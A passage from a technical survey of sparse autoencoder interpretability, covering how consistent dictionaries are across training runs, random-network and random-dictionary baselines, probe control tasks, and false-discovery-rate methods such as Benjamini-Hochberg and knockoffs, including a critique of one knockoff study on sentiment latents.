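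However, the unstable atoms did not point in arbitrary directions. A classifier trained to recognise them in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, with F1 scores of around 0.7. The atoms also varied along similar main directions from run to run. The researchers conclude that different runs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

They showed how this could happen with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. When many features share a plane, different sets of atoms can reconstruct them about equally well, much as differently rotated sets of atoms can represent the circle of weekdays.

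However, the space the researchers found in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable atoms spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable atoms. Two sets of atoms that cover so much of the space would overlap considerably anyway. The researchers do not claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply in these autoencoders, although the latents could still have automatic descriptions with high scores. This is some evidence that stable latents depend on what the network learned in training.

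A researcher could also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from different dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method requires training several autoencoders instead of one, and it would preserve any mistake that most runs share.

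### Why the same atoms can have different coefficients

Even if every run found the same atoms, the coefficients might differ. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, and for any encoder, another encoder reconstructs the activations equally well but uses different latents on some inputs. One such dictionary has four atoms in two dimensions.

| Atom | Direction |
|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) |
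| Tennis | (0, 1) |
| Mostly French | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Mostly tennis | (0.45, 0.89) |

Suppose a French text about tennis has the activation (1, 1), and an encoder may activate two latents. One encoder can give the French and tennis latents strengths of 1 each. Another can use two latents that each mix French and tennis, with strengths of about 0.75 each. Both encoders allow an exact reconstruction, but they have no active latents in common.

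The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M. The average cosine between paired atoms was 0.81, about the same as in Song and colleagues' study, but the overlap between active latents was only 0.40, meaning that about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token were the same in both runs. Some of the disagreement must come from atoms without a close counterpart, so this result does not isolate the effect in the theorem. It does show that the similarity of the atoms can overstate how well two runs agree.

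The researchers rule out such ambiguity with their approximate version of the restricted isometry property, which covers only groups of atoms that occur in the data. If S is the set of latents active on at least one of two random inputs, the inequality that defines the property must hold, with a small δ, for every list of strengths that is zero outside S. The four atoms in the example fail this test, because French and tennis can cancel the two mixtures exactly.

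Finding δ for every pair of inputs would take too long, so the researchers instead sum each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in a group, then average these sums over the group. The average is zero if the atoms are all at right angles to one another, and 0.64 for a group containing only the two mixtures, whose cosine is 0.8. They apply this measure to the 2k latents with the largest values on an input, before the autoencoder discards all but k of them, because these latents are the most likely to compete with one another.

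They prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same atoms and coefficients if both satisfy this condition, reconstruct every activation accurately, and are trained on varied enough data. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After a conference accepted the paper, the researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They found that their assumption about varied data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

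### An autoencoder designed for consistency

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) changes TopK in two ways. First, it allows negative strengths and keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values (AbsTopK). A single atom can then represent a direction that can be positive or negative, which requires two opposite atoms in an ordinary autoencoder. Second, it adds the average of squared cosines to the loss as a penalty. A variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoding step with five, each of which revises the strengths from the previous step.

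| Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The iSAE was more consistent than TopK, but the improvement came from allowing negative strengths, as AbsTopK does. Adding the penalty lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.53. But on the vision model DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59, while AbsTopK alone made almost no difference.

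The penalty helped orthogonal matching pursuit, an independent method that searches for each input's coefficients separately, but not the autoencoder's own encoder. With the Pythia dictionaries, the method's overlap between runs rose from 0.40 with AbsTopK to 0.47 with iSAE, so the penalty seems to make the dictionary less ambiguous.

The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia and the least consistent coefficients. But on artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, it had a near-perfect overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for TopK. That comparison is unfair to TopK because about half of the true strengths were negative and TopK can only use positive ones. The researchers suspect that training on real activations gets stuck at different solutions in different runs.

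Greater consistency did not make the dictionaries more useful in the researchers' tests. Accuracy on sparse probing was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four types, and TopK did best at removing spurious correlations.

### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common but fewer than half when their frequencies had a long tail, and the other three types recovered less than a tenth in either case. The low recovery was hard to detect from the reconstruction error. With long-tailed frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK explained about 67%, although only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

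The test was also extreme. For these sizes, k ln(m/k) is about 101, so even before multiplying by a constant, compressed sensing theory requires more than the 100 available dimensions. Even an autoencoder with all the right atoms would often misidentify which were active on a given input. Learning the atoms is a different problem because training can combine evidence from many inputs, which may be why TopK could succeed at all. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents left less room for alternative solutions.

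Choi and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. They combined four feature counts with four frequency distributions, for 16 settings. Each autoencoder had as many latents as there were true features and trained on a million examples, repeated five times. The table gives the average cosine between TopK's atoms and the true features after one-to-one pairing. In the last column, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second column applies the optimistic estimate for recovering one given signal, 2k ln(m/k) + 2k.

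| True features | Estimated dimensions needed | TopK, equal frequencies | TopK, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 590 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 6,144 | 680 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 720 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 760 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

When all features were equally frequent, TopK's recovery fell from nearly perfect to a score of 0.18 as the number of features grew. That is hardly better than chance, since a random direction has a cosine of about 0.14 with the nearest of 12,288 random features in this space. With long-tailed frequencies, the decline was more gradual. A long tail made recovery worse when there were 3,072 features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data, but better when there were 12,288, presumably because some features were then common enough to learn.

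TopK did almost perfectly in both studies at similar dictionary sizes, with 3,200 features in one and 3,072 in the other. But it succeeded in 100 dimensions, when by the estimate it needs about 240, and failed in 768 dimensions, which by the same estimate are just enough. This suggests that the number of atoms the autoencoder has to learn matters more than whether the dimensions suffice in principle.

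The studies also score recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues compare each feature with its nearest latent, while Choi and colleagues match features and latents one to one. That difference could not explain a score of 0.18, but unequal amounts of training might explain part of the gap.

### The encoder's share of the error

An ordinary encoder applies the same quick calculation to every input. Researchers call this amortised inference because the work of learning the calculation is spread over all the inputs. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by not working out the best coefficients for each input separately.

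Choi and colleagues measured this gap by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and optimising the coefficients for each input. For TopK with 3,072 equally common features, this raised the correlation between the estimated and true strengths from 0.86 to 0.95 and the variance explained from 81% to 92%. For ReLU, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, TopK's correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary had the wrong atoms, which better coefficients cannot correct.

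The researchers then asked whether poor coefficients during training also lead to poor atoms. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), alternates between finding coefficients and adjusting atoms, like Olshausen and Field's 1996 method, and has no encoder.

1. For each input, it finds non-negative coefficients that minimise the reconstruction error plus an ℓ1 penalty.
2. It keeps the latents with non-zero coefficients and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
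3. It holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty on very similar atoms that are active on the same input.

ConSDL recovered the atoms and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where TopK failed. TopK therefore failed even though the data contained enough information for recovery. But the artificial data fit ConSDL's assumptions exactly, since every activation was a sparse sum of random directions with positive strengths.

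### Results on real models

Choi and colleagues also compared ConSDL with six types of autoencoder on two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They trained each method with three seeds, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. ConSDL's average cosine between paired atoms was 0.84, and its average correlation between coefficients was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the six autoencoders' averages, so those averages were about 0.71 and 0.57.

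ConSDL's gains over the strongest alternative on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%, and came mainly from the vision models. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.8% below the best autoencoder for atom consistency and 1.1% above the best one for coefficient consistency. Its main advantage is that it did well on both measures, whereas the autoencoder with the most consistent atoms had much less consistent coefficients.

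With optimised coefficients alone, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms in one Pythia dictionary were dead, and the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.29. Recalculating the strengths eliminated the dead atoms and raised the similarity to 0.84, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The penalty on similar atoms removed these and lowered the similarity slightly, to 0.81.

For the largest Pythia dictionary, ConSDL took about ten times as long as TopK to train per token, and about 22 times as long to compute coefficients afterwards. The researchers have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. It also did not clearly improve the detection of labelled concepts. On 113 language tasks, probes on five ConSDL latents did slightly worse than probes on five TopK latents for both language models.

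### What consistency can prove

Nelson and colleagues regard consistency as a minimum requirement, because two runs that imply different mechanisms cannot both be right about how the network works. This is a good argument against treating any single dictionary as the complete list of features, but a weaker one against treating it as a partial list. If a network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could each find real features but include different rare ones.

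Dictionaries can match the true features closely and still differ between runs. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good candidates for the same feature, and the choice among them varied.

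Consistency is even weaker evidence that the atoms are correct. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but they are all at right angles, so it cannot recover features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can also make the same mistake in every run. In the earlier example of words beginning with S, the dictionary with a separate combined atom for "short" has a lower loss than the correct one, so training should move towards it from every seed.

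Consistency and correctness might conflict when choosing k, the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose found that lower values of k gave more consistent dictionaries, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that low values force atoms to mix several features, so choosing k only for consistency might produce atoms that mix the same features in each run. Song and colleagues, however, report that consistency falls when k is too low as well as when it is too high, and they recommend using consistency to choose k. Near-duplicate atoms can also inflate measured consistency. When Choi and colleagues removed them from the Pythia dictionary trained without a penalty on similar atoms, its average cosine between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

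Choi and colleagues' simulations offer the best evidence that consistency is still informative. Across all methods and settings, the consistency of atoms between runs correlated at 0.90 with their similarity to the true features. For coefficients, the correlation was 0.99. However, the simulated features were active independently of one another, so neither absorption nor hedging could occur. Real concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" occur together, and the correlation might be much weaker for them.

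Agreement between seeds also doesn't imply agreement between dictionary sizes. In a small ConSDL dictionary for the vision model CLIP, one atom responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, with four times as many active latents, it corresponded to six atoms for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, each with a cosine of 0.65–0.75 to the original. ReLU and TopK autoencoders kept a nearly identical retriever atom at both sizes. ConSDL's atoms agreed best between seeds, but they also split the most as the dictionary grew. Across the four models, 45–55% of its consistent atoms in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12–37% for ReLU and fewer for TopK.

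## Do the findings exceed what chance would produce?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis that tested many small volumes of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some of those volumes seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Repeating the analysis on the same scan would have given the same result. Two autoencoders can likewise produce matching latents that have nothing to do with what a network has learned.

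*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate from a finite sample of activations. Researchers should therefore report the explanation's uncertainty and compare the explanation with a null hypothesis, which specifies what the method would find if the explanation were false.

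Researchers can build a null hypothesis by randomising different things, and each choice tests a different claim.

| What the researcher randomises | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The labels | Whether the method fits the real concept better than a meaningless one |
| The network's weights | Whether the result depends on what the network learned |
| Part of the dictionary | Whether the result depends on what the autoencoder learned |

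### Probes on random networks

To test a probe, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates it as

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

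The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Linear probes used the average activation at each layer to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

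Random networks do so well because each word still has its own vector. Averaging these vectors over a review gives a rough record of its words, and a probe can learn that "terrible" predicts a negative review. The result shows that a probe could reach similar accuracy without anything BERT had learned, but it doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. A label that depends on more than which words are present would make a better test.

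A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the later blocks. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the activations had passed through all the random blocks. The trained blocks improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layers they did clearly better than the random blocks. Most of the geographical information the probes found was therefore already in the embeddings.

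### Control tasks

A researcher can also keep the network and shuffle the labels of individual examples. Shuffling removes their relation to the inputs, so even a very flexible probe will do no better than chance on held-out data. Shuffling is therefore a good check for chance results, but it cannot measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. In the control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence of the training and test data. For example, "dog" might always have the tag for a past-tense verb. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

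They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real tags and on arbitrary ones.

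Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

This explanation also exposes a weakness of the method, since a high control score may mean either that the probe is too flexible or that the activation clearly identifies each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe that used prompts scored 74.5% on control tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but another test there found the opposite.

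*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy, and researchers do not need control tasks to tune the probe.

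Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average gain was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

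### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to test the sceptics' prediction that random networks also yield many easily labelled latents. They tested each model with its weights from before training and with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else.

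Researchers trained TopK autoencoders on trained and random versions of each model, had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in small models.

A further control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that even two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common. Descriptions of latents from this control scored barely above chance, which shows that the scoring method could detect when latents had no consistent pattern. The similarity between trained and random networks therefore wasn't just a failure of that method.

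A random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. If an activation is Az, where z is sparse, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WA)z. The directions change, but the same few features produce the result. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that a random network with a ReLU can make its input look sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

The latents themselves differed, however. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those latents represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it stayed lower, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A description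 such as "the word 'dog'" is easy to test, but a latent that fits it can be found in a network that has learned nothing.

The sceptics' prediction is therefore partly right, which weakens high description scores as evidence of learned features. This does not show that trained and random networks have equally informative dictionaries. In the earlier SAEBench comparison, a random network's dictionaries scored much lower than a trained network's, even on automatic descriptions, and it isn't clear why Heap and colleagues' result differs.

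### Random dictionaries for trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines.

| Baseline | Random part | Trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Atoms, which never change | Encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting atoms, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions | Encoder, and the atoms within that limit |
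| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions, which never change | Activation thresholds and atoms |

The experiments used 73,728 latents for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. On Gemma's layer 12, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, measured with the RAVEL test.

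No single baseline achieved all three of these scores. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on that layer.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
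| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did best of the three at probing but worst at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at editing but did much worse than it with five latents.

The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One failed baseline on Llama scored 0.485 for editing, even though it explained none of the variance and its probes were no better than guessing. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore much closer to the 0.5 expected from doing nothing than to the trained autoencoder's 0.72. On the other two layers, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53, so their closeness to the baselines is uninformative.

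Even with three seeds, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. The 19 comparisons without a significant difference do not establish that the autoencoders were equally good, because three seeds give little power to detect small differences.

### How random the baselines are

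Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any of the 73,728 soft-frozen atoms can align with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the autoencoder must work by combining nearly random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But an atom can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it exactly.

Requiring a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction allows an atom to turn by up to 37 degrees. The atom can then reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. This is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers also tried stricter limits, which leave less room for learning.

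| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a feature at right angles | Variance explained | Probe on 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score falls to 0.56 when the atoms are frozen, but rises to 0.68 when they can turn by 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95). The atoms' learned component therefore seems to matter a great deal for editing, even when it is much smaller than the random component.

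Single-latent probing scores hardly depend on the limit because they, like interpretability scores, depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders. A latent can detect French accurately even if its atom points in a random direction. The frozen decoder's best probing score also came from atoms drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so even the random directions contained some information about the data.

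The frozen encoder is a stricter test of what a latent detects. It had a probing score of 0.64, and roughly 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7. Among 73,728 random directions, some will respond to almost any common concept, so a moderately good probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the concept.

The researchers also found that a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most atoms were still close to their starting directions. It explained 86% by the end. They suggest that ordinary autoencoders may therefore learn mostly by small adjustments.

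Comparisons between seeds are evidence against this explanation for many latents. If two soft-frozen atoms from different runs both turn as far as possible towards the same feature, and that feature is at right angles to both starting directions, their cosine will be only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, however, the average latent had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of other runs. The matching atoms must have moved well away from their random starts.

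The baseline results are therefore good evidence that common tests cannot validate a dictionary's atoms, but they don't show that trained atoms are random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside each new type of autoencoder and comparing the scores on each test separately.

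### Correcting for thousands of tests

Suppose a researcher tests 32,768 latents for association with a label and selects every latent with a p-value below 0.05. Even if none has a real association, about 1,640 will pass. The bound on chance correlations gives the score that the best irrelevant latent is likely to reach, but researchers also need a rule to decide how many latents to select.

The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, it lowers a limit of 0.05 to about 0.0000015. This keeps the probability of any false selection below 5%, but it can exclude many relevant latents. Researchers who plan to examine the selected latents further may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected latents that have no real association with the label.

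Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple procedure for this in 1995. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with the limit iq/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the target FDR. The researcher then selects every latent up to and including the largest rank whose p-value is no greater than its limit. Here is an example with eight latents and a target of 10%.

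| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.0375 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.0500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.0625 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.0750 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.0875 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.830 | 0.1000 | No | No |

The second latent exceeds its own limit, but the procedure selects it because the fourth is within its limit. If all eight latents were irrelevant, we would expect 8 × 0.048, or about 0.38, p-values of 0.048 or less. Four latents have such p-values, so the estimated false share is 0.38/4, just under 10%. An uncorrected limit of 0.1 would select five latents, while the Bonferroni correction would select only the first.

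The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. Another version allows any dependence, but it is much less sensitive because it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 latents.

The p-values must also be accurate. Shuffling the labels gives usable p-values even for rarely active latents, where standard formulas can fail. In the earlier glacier example, an irrelevant latent that is active only on the one glacier text among 100 matches the label perfectly. A shuffled label has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on that text, so the latent's p-value is 0.01, which is unremarkable among thousands of latents.

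Testing many latents also requires many shuffles. Twenty can be enough for a single test, but one latent among 32,768 needs a p-value of at most 0.000003 to pass the first Benjamini–Hochberg limit at a target false discovery rate of 10%. This takes about 330,000 shuffles. Fewer are enough if many latents have equally small p-values.

### Stability selection

A researcher may also want to know whether a method would select the same features if the labelled examples changed. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection for this purpose in 2010.

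1. Draw a random half of the labelled examples.
2. Run a selection method, such as the lasso, on that half and record which latents it selects.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
4. Keep the latents selected in at least a share π of the runs, such as 80%.

The threshold gives a limit on false selections if irrelevant latents are all equally likely to be selected and the method does no worse than guessing. Suppose the lasso selects an average of r latents out of p. An irrelevant latent then has a probability of at most r/p of being selected on one half of the data, and at most (r/p)² of being selected on both of two separate halves. A latent selected in a share π of all halves must be selected on both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. The expected number of false selections is therefore at most

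r² / [(2π − 1)p].

If the lasso selects 20 latents out of 512 on average and π is 0.8, this is 400/(0.6 × 512), or about 1.3.

This method has the lasso's difficulty with duplicates. If it selects one of two equally good French latents in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither will reach 80%. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping very similar latents before they start.

### Knockoffs

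Model-X knockoffs pair each latent with an artificial variable that resembles it but adds no information about the label. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues published the method in 2018, building on his earlier work with Rina Barber. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders.

Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also add no information about the label beyond what the original latents contain, which the researcher can ensure by creating them without looking at the labels. The procedure has four steps.

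1. Create a knockoff for every latent.
2. Train one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent j, calculate Wⱼ, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
4. Choose a threshold t and select the latents with Wⱼ of at least t.

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The researcher uses the smallest t for which

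(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Suppose ten latents have W values of 5.0, 4.1, 3.6, 3.0, 2.4, −1.8, 1.5, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.4, and the target FDR is 20%.

| Threshold t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Lower thresholds also fail, so the researcher uses 2.4 and selects five latents. Because of the extra 1 in the formula, the method selects either at least ten latents or none when the target is 10%.

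The correlation tests used with Benjamini–Hochberg measure whether a latent is associated with the label at all, while knockoffs test whether it provides information about the label that the other latents do not. Under knockoffs, two latents that are exact copies of each other therefore both count as irrelevant, even if each predicts the label perfectly.

### A knockoff study of sentiment

Enkhbayar used an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The method has to estimate the covariance between every pair of latents, so he first kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10%, he selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 of the 512 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

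Choosing the 512 latents without looking at the labels does not bias the test, but it excludes more than 98% of the dictionary, including informative but rare latents. It also changes what the test means, because a selected latent only needs to add information beyond what the other 511 provide, and it may be a proxy for a better latent that the first step removed.

The main weakness is how he made the knockoffs, which he drew from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest. A normally distributed knockoff is practically never exactly zero and can be negative. The original is therefore easy to distinguish from its knockoff, which violates the condition that exchanging them leaves the distribution unchanged.

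Enkhbayar claims in one place that the guarantee requires no assumption of normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that it relies on a normal model of the latents. The true FDR could therefore be above 10%. A simple check would be to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels and count how many latents it selects, but he reports no such test. He also reports only one random seed, and new knockoffs might lead to a different selection.

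Even if the guarantee holds, an FDR of 10% is an average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false selections, contrary to what the paper suggests.

Two other results in the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. Enkhbayar selected latents for their high W, so some separation from the others was inevitable. The selected latents' average W was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the others. The paper calls a ratio of 2–3 meaningful, but taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

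The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured only on its training data. The paper attributes this figure in one place to the selected latents alone and in another to all 512 latents and their knockoffs. The difference matters because more variables allow more overfitting. With 4,096 sentences and random labels, ordinary least squares would correctly classify about 72% of the training sentences using 1,024 irrelevant variables, and about 57% using 129. The classifier's ℓ1 penalty would reduce such overfitting, but measuring by how much would require held-out sentences.

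Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because a latent can fail the test when another latent carries the same information or when 4,096 sentences are too few to detect a weak effect. A latent that fails may also accurately represent something unrelated to sentiment, such as French or baseball.

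The unselected latents' scores suggest that some were relevant. Their average W was 0.011. If they had all been irrelevant, the average should have been negative, because the threshold had removed the largest positive values and left the largest negative ones. But the mismatch between the latents and their knockoffs could also have made the average positive.

The paper also describes latents with strongly negative W as "actively misleading" for the task. Under the method's own assumptions, irrelevant latents produce such values by chance, and the procedure uses those values to estimate how many selections are false.

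Passing the test also doesn't make a latent "real" in the sense of the paper's title. A latent that responds only to the word "terrible" should pass, but a dictionary for a network with random weights could contain one too. Applying the same procedure to a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights would show how many of the selections depend on what the model learned.

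## Do dictionary features help when labelled examples are few?

A latent can predict a label far better than chance and still be of little practical use, because a plain probe on the raw activation may predict the label just as well. Dictionaries should have the greatest advantage over such a probe when labels are scarce. If a few latents already match the concept, the researcher only has to find them, which in principle takes far fewer labels than fitting a probe to every dimension of the activation. A probe on those latents should also keep working on new kinds of text, because it depends on the concept rather than on whatever else distinguished the training examples.

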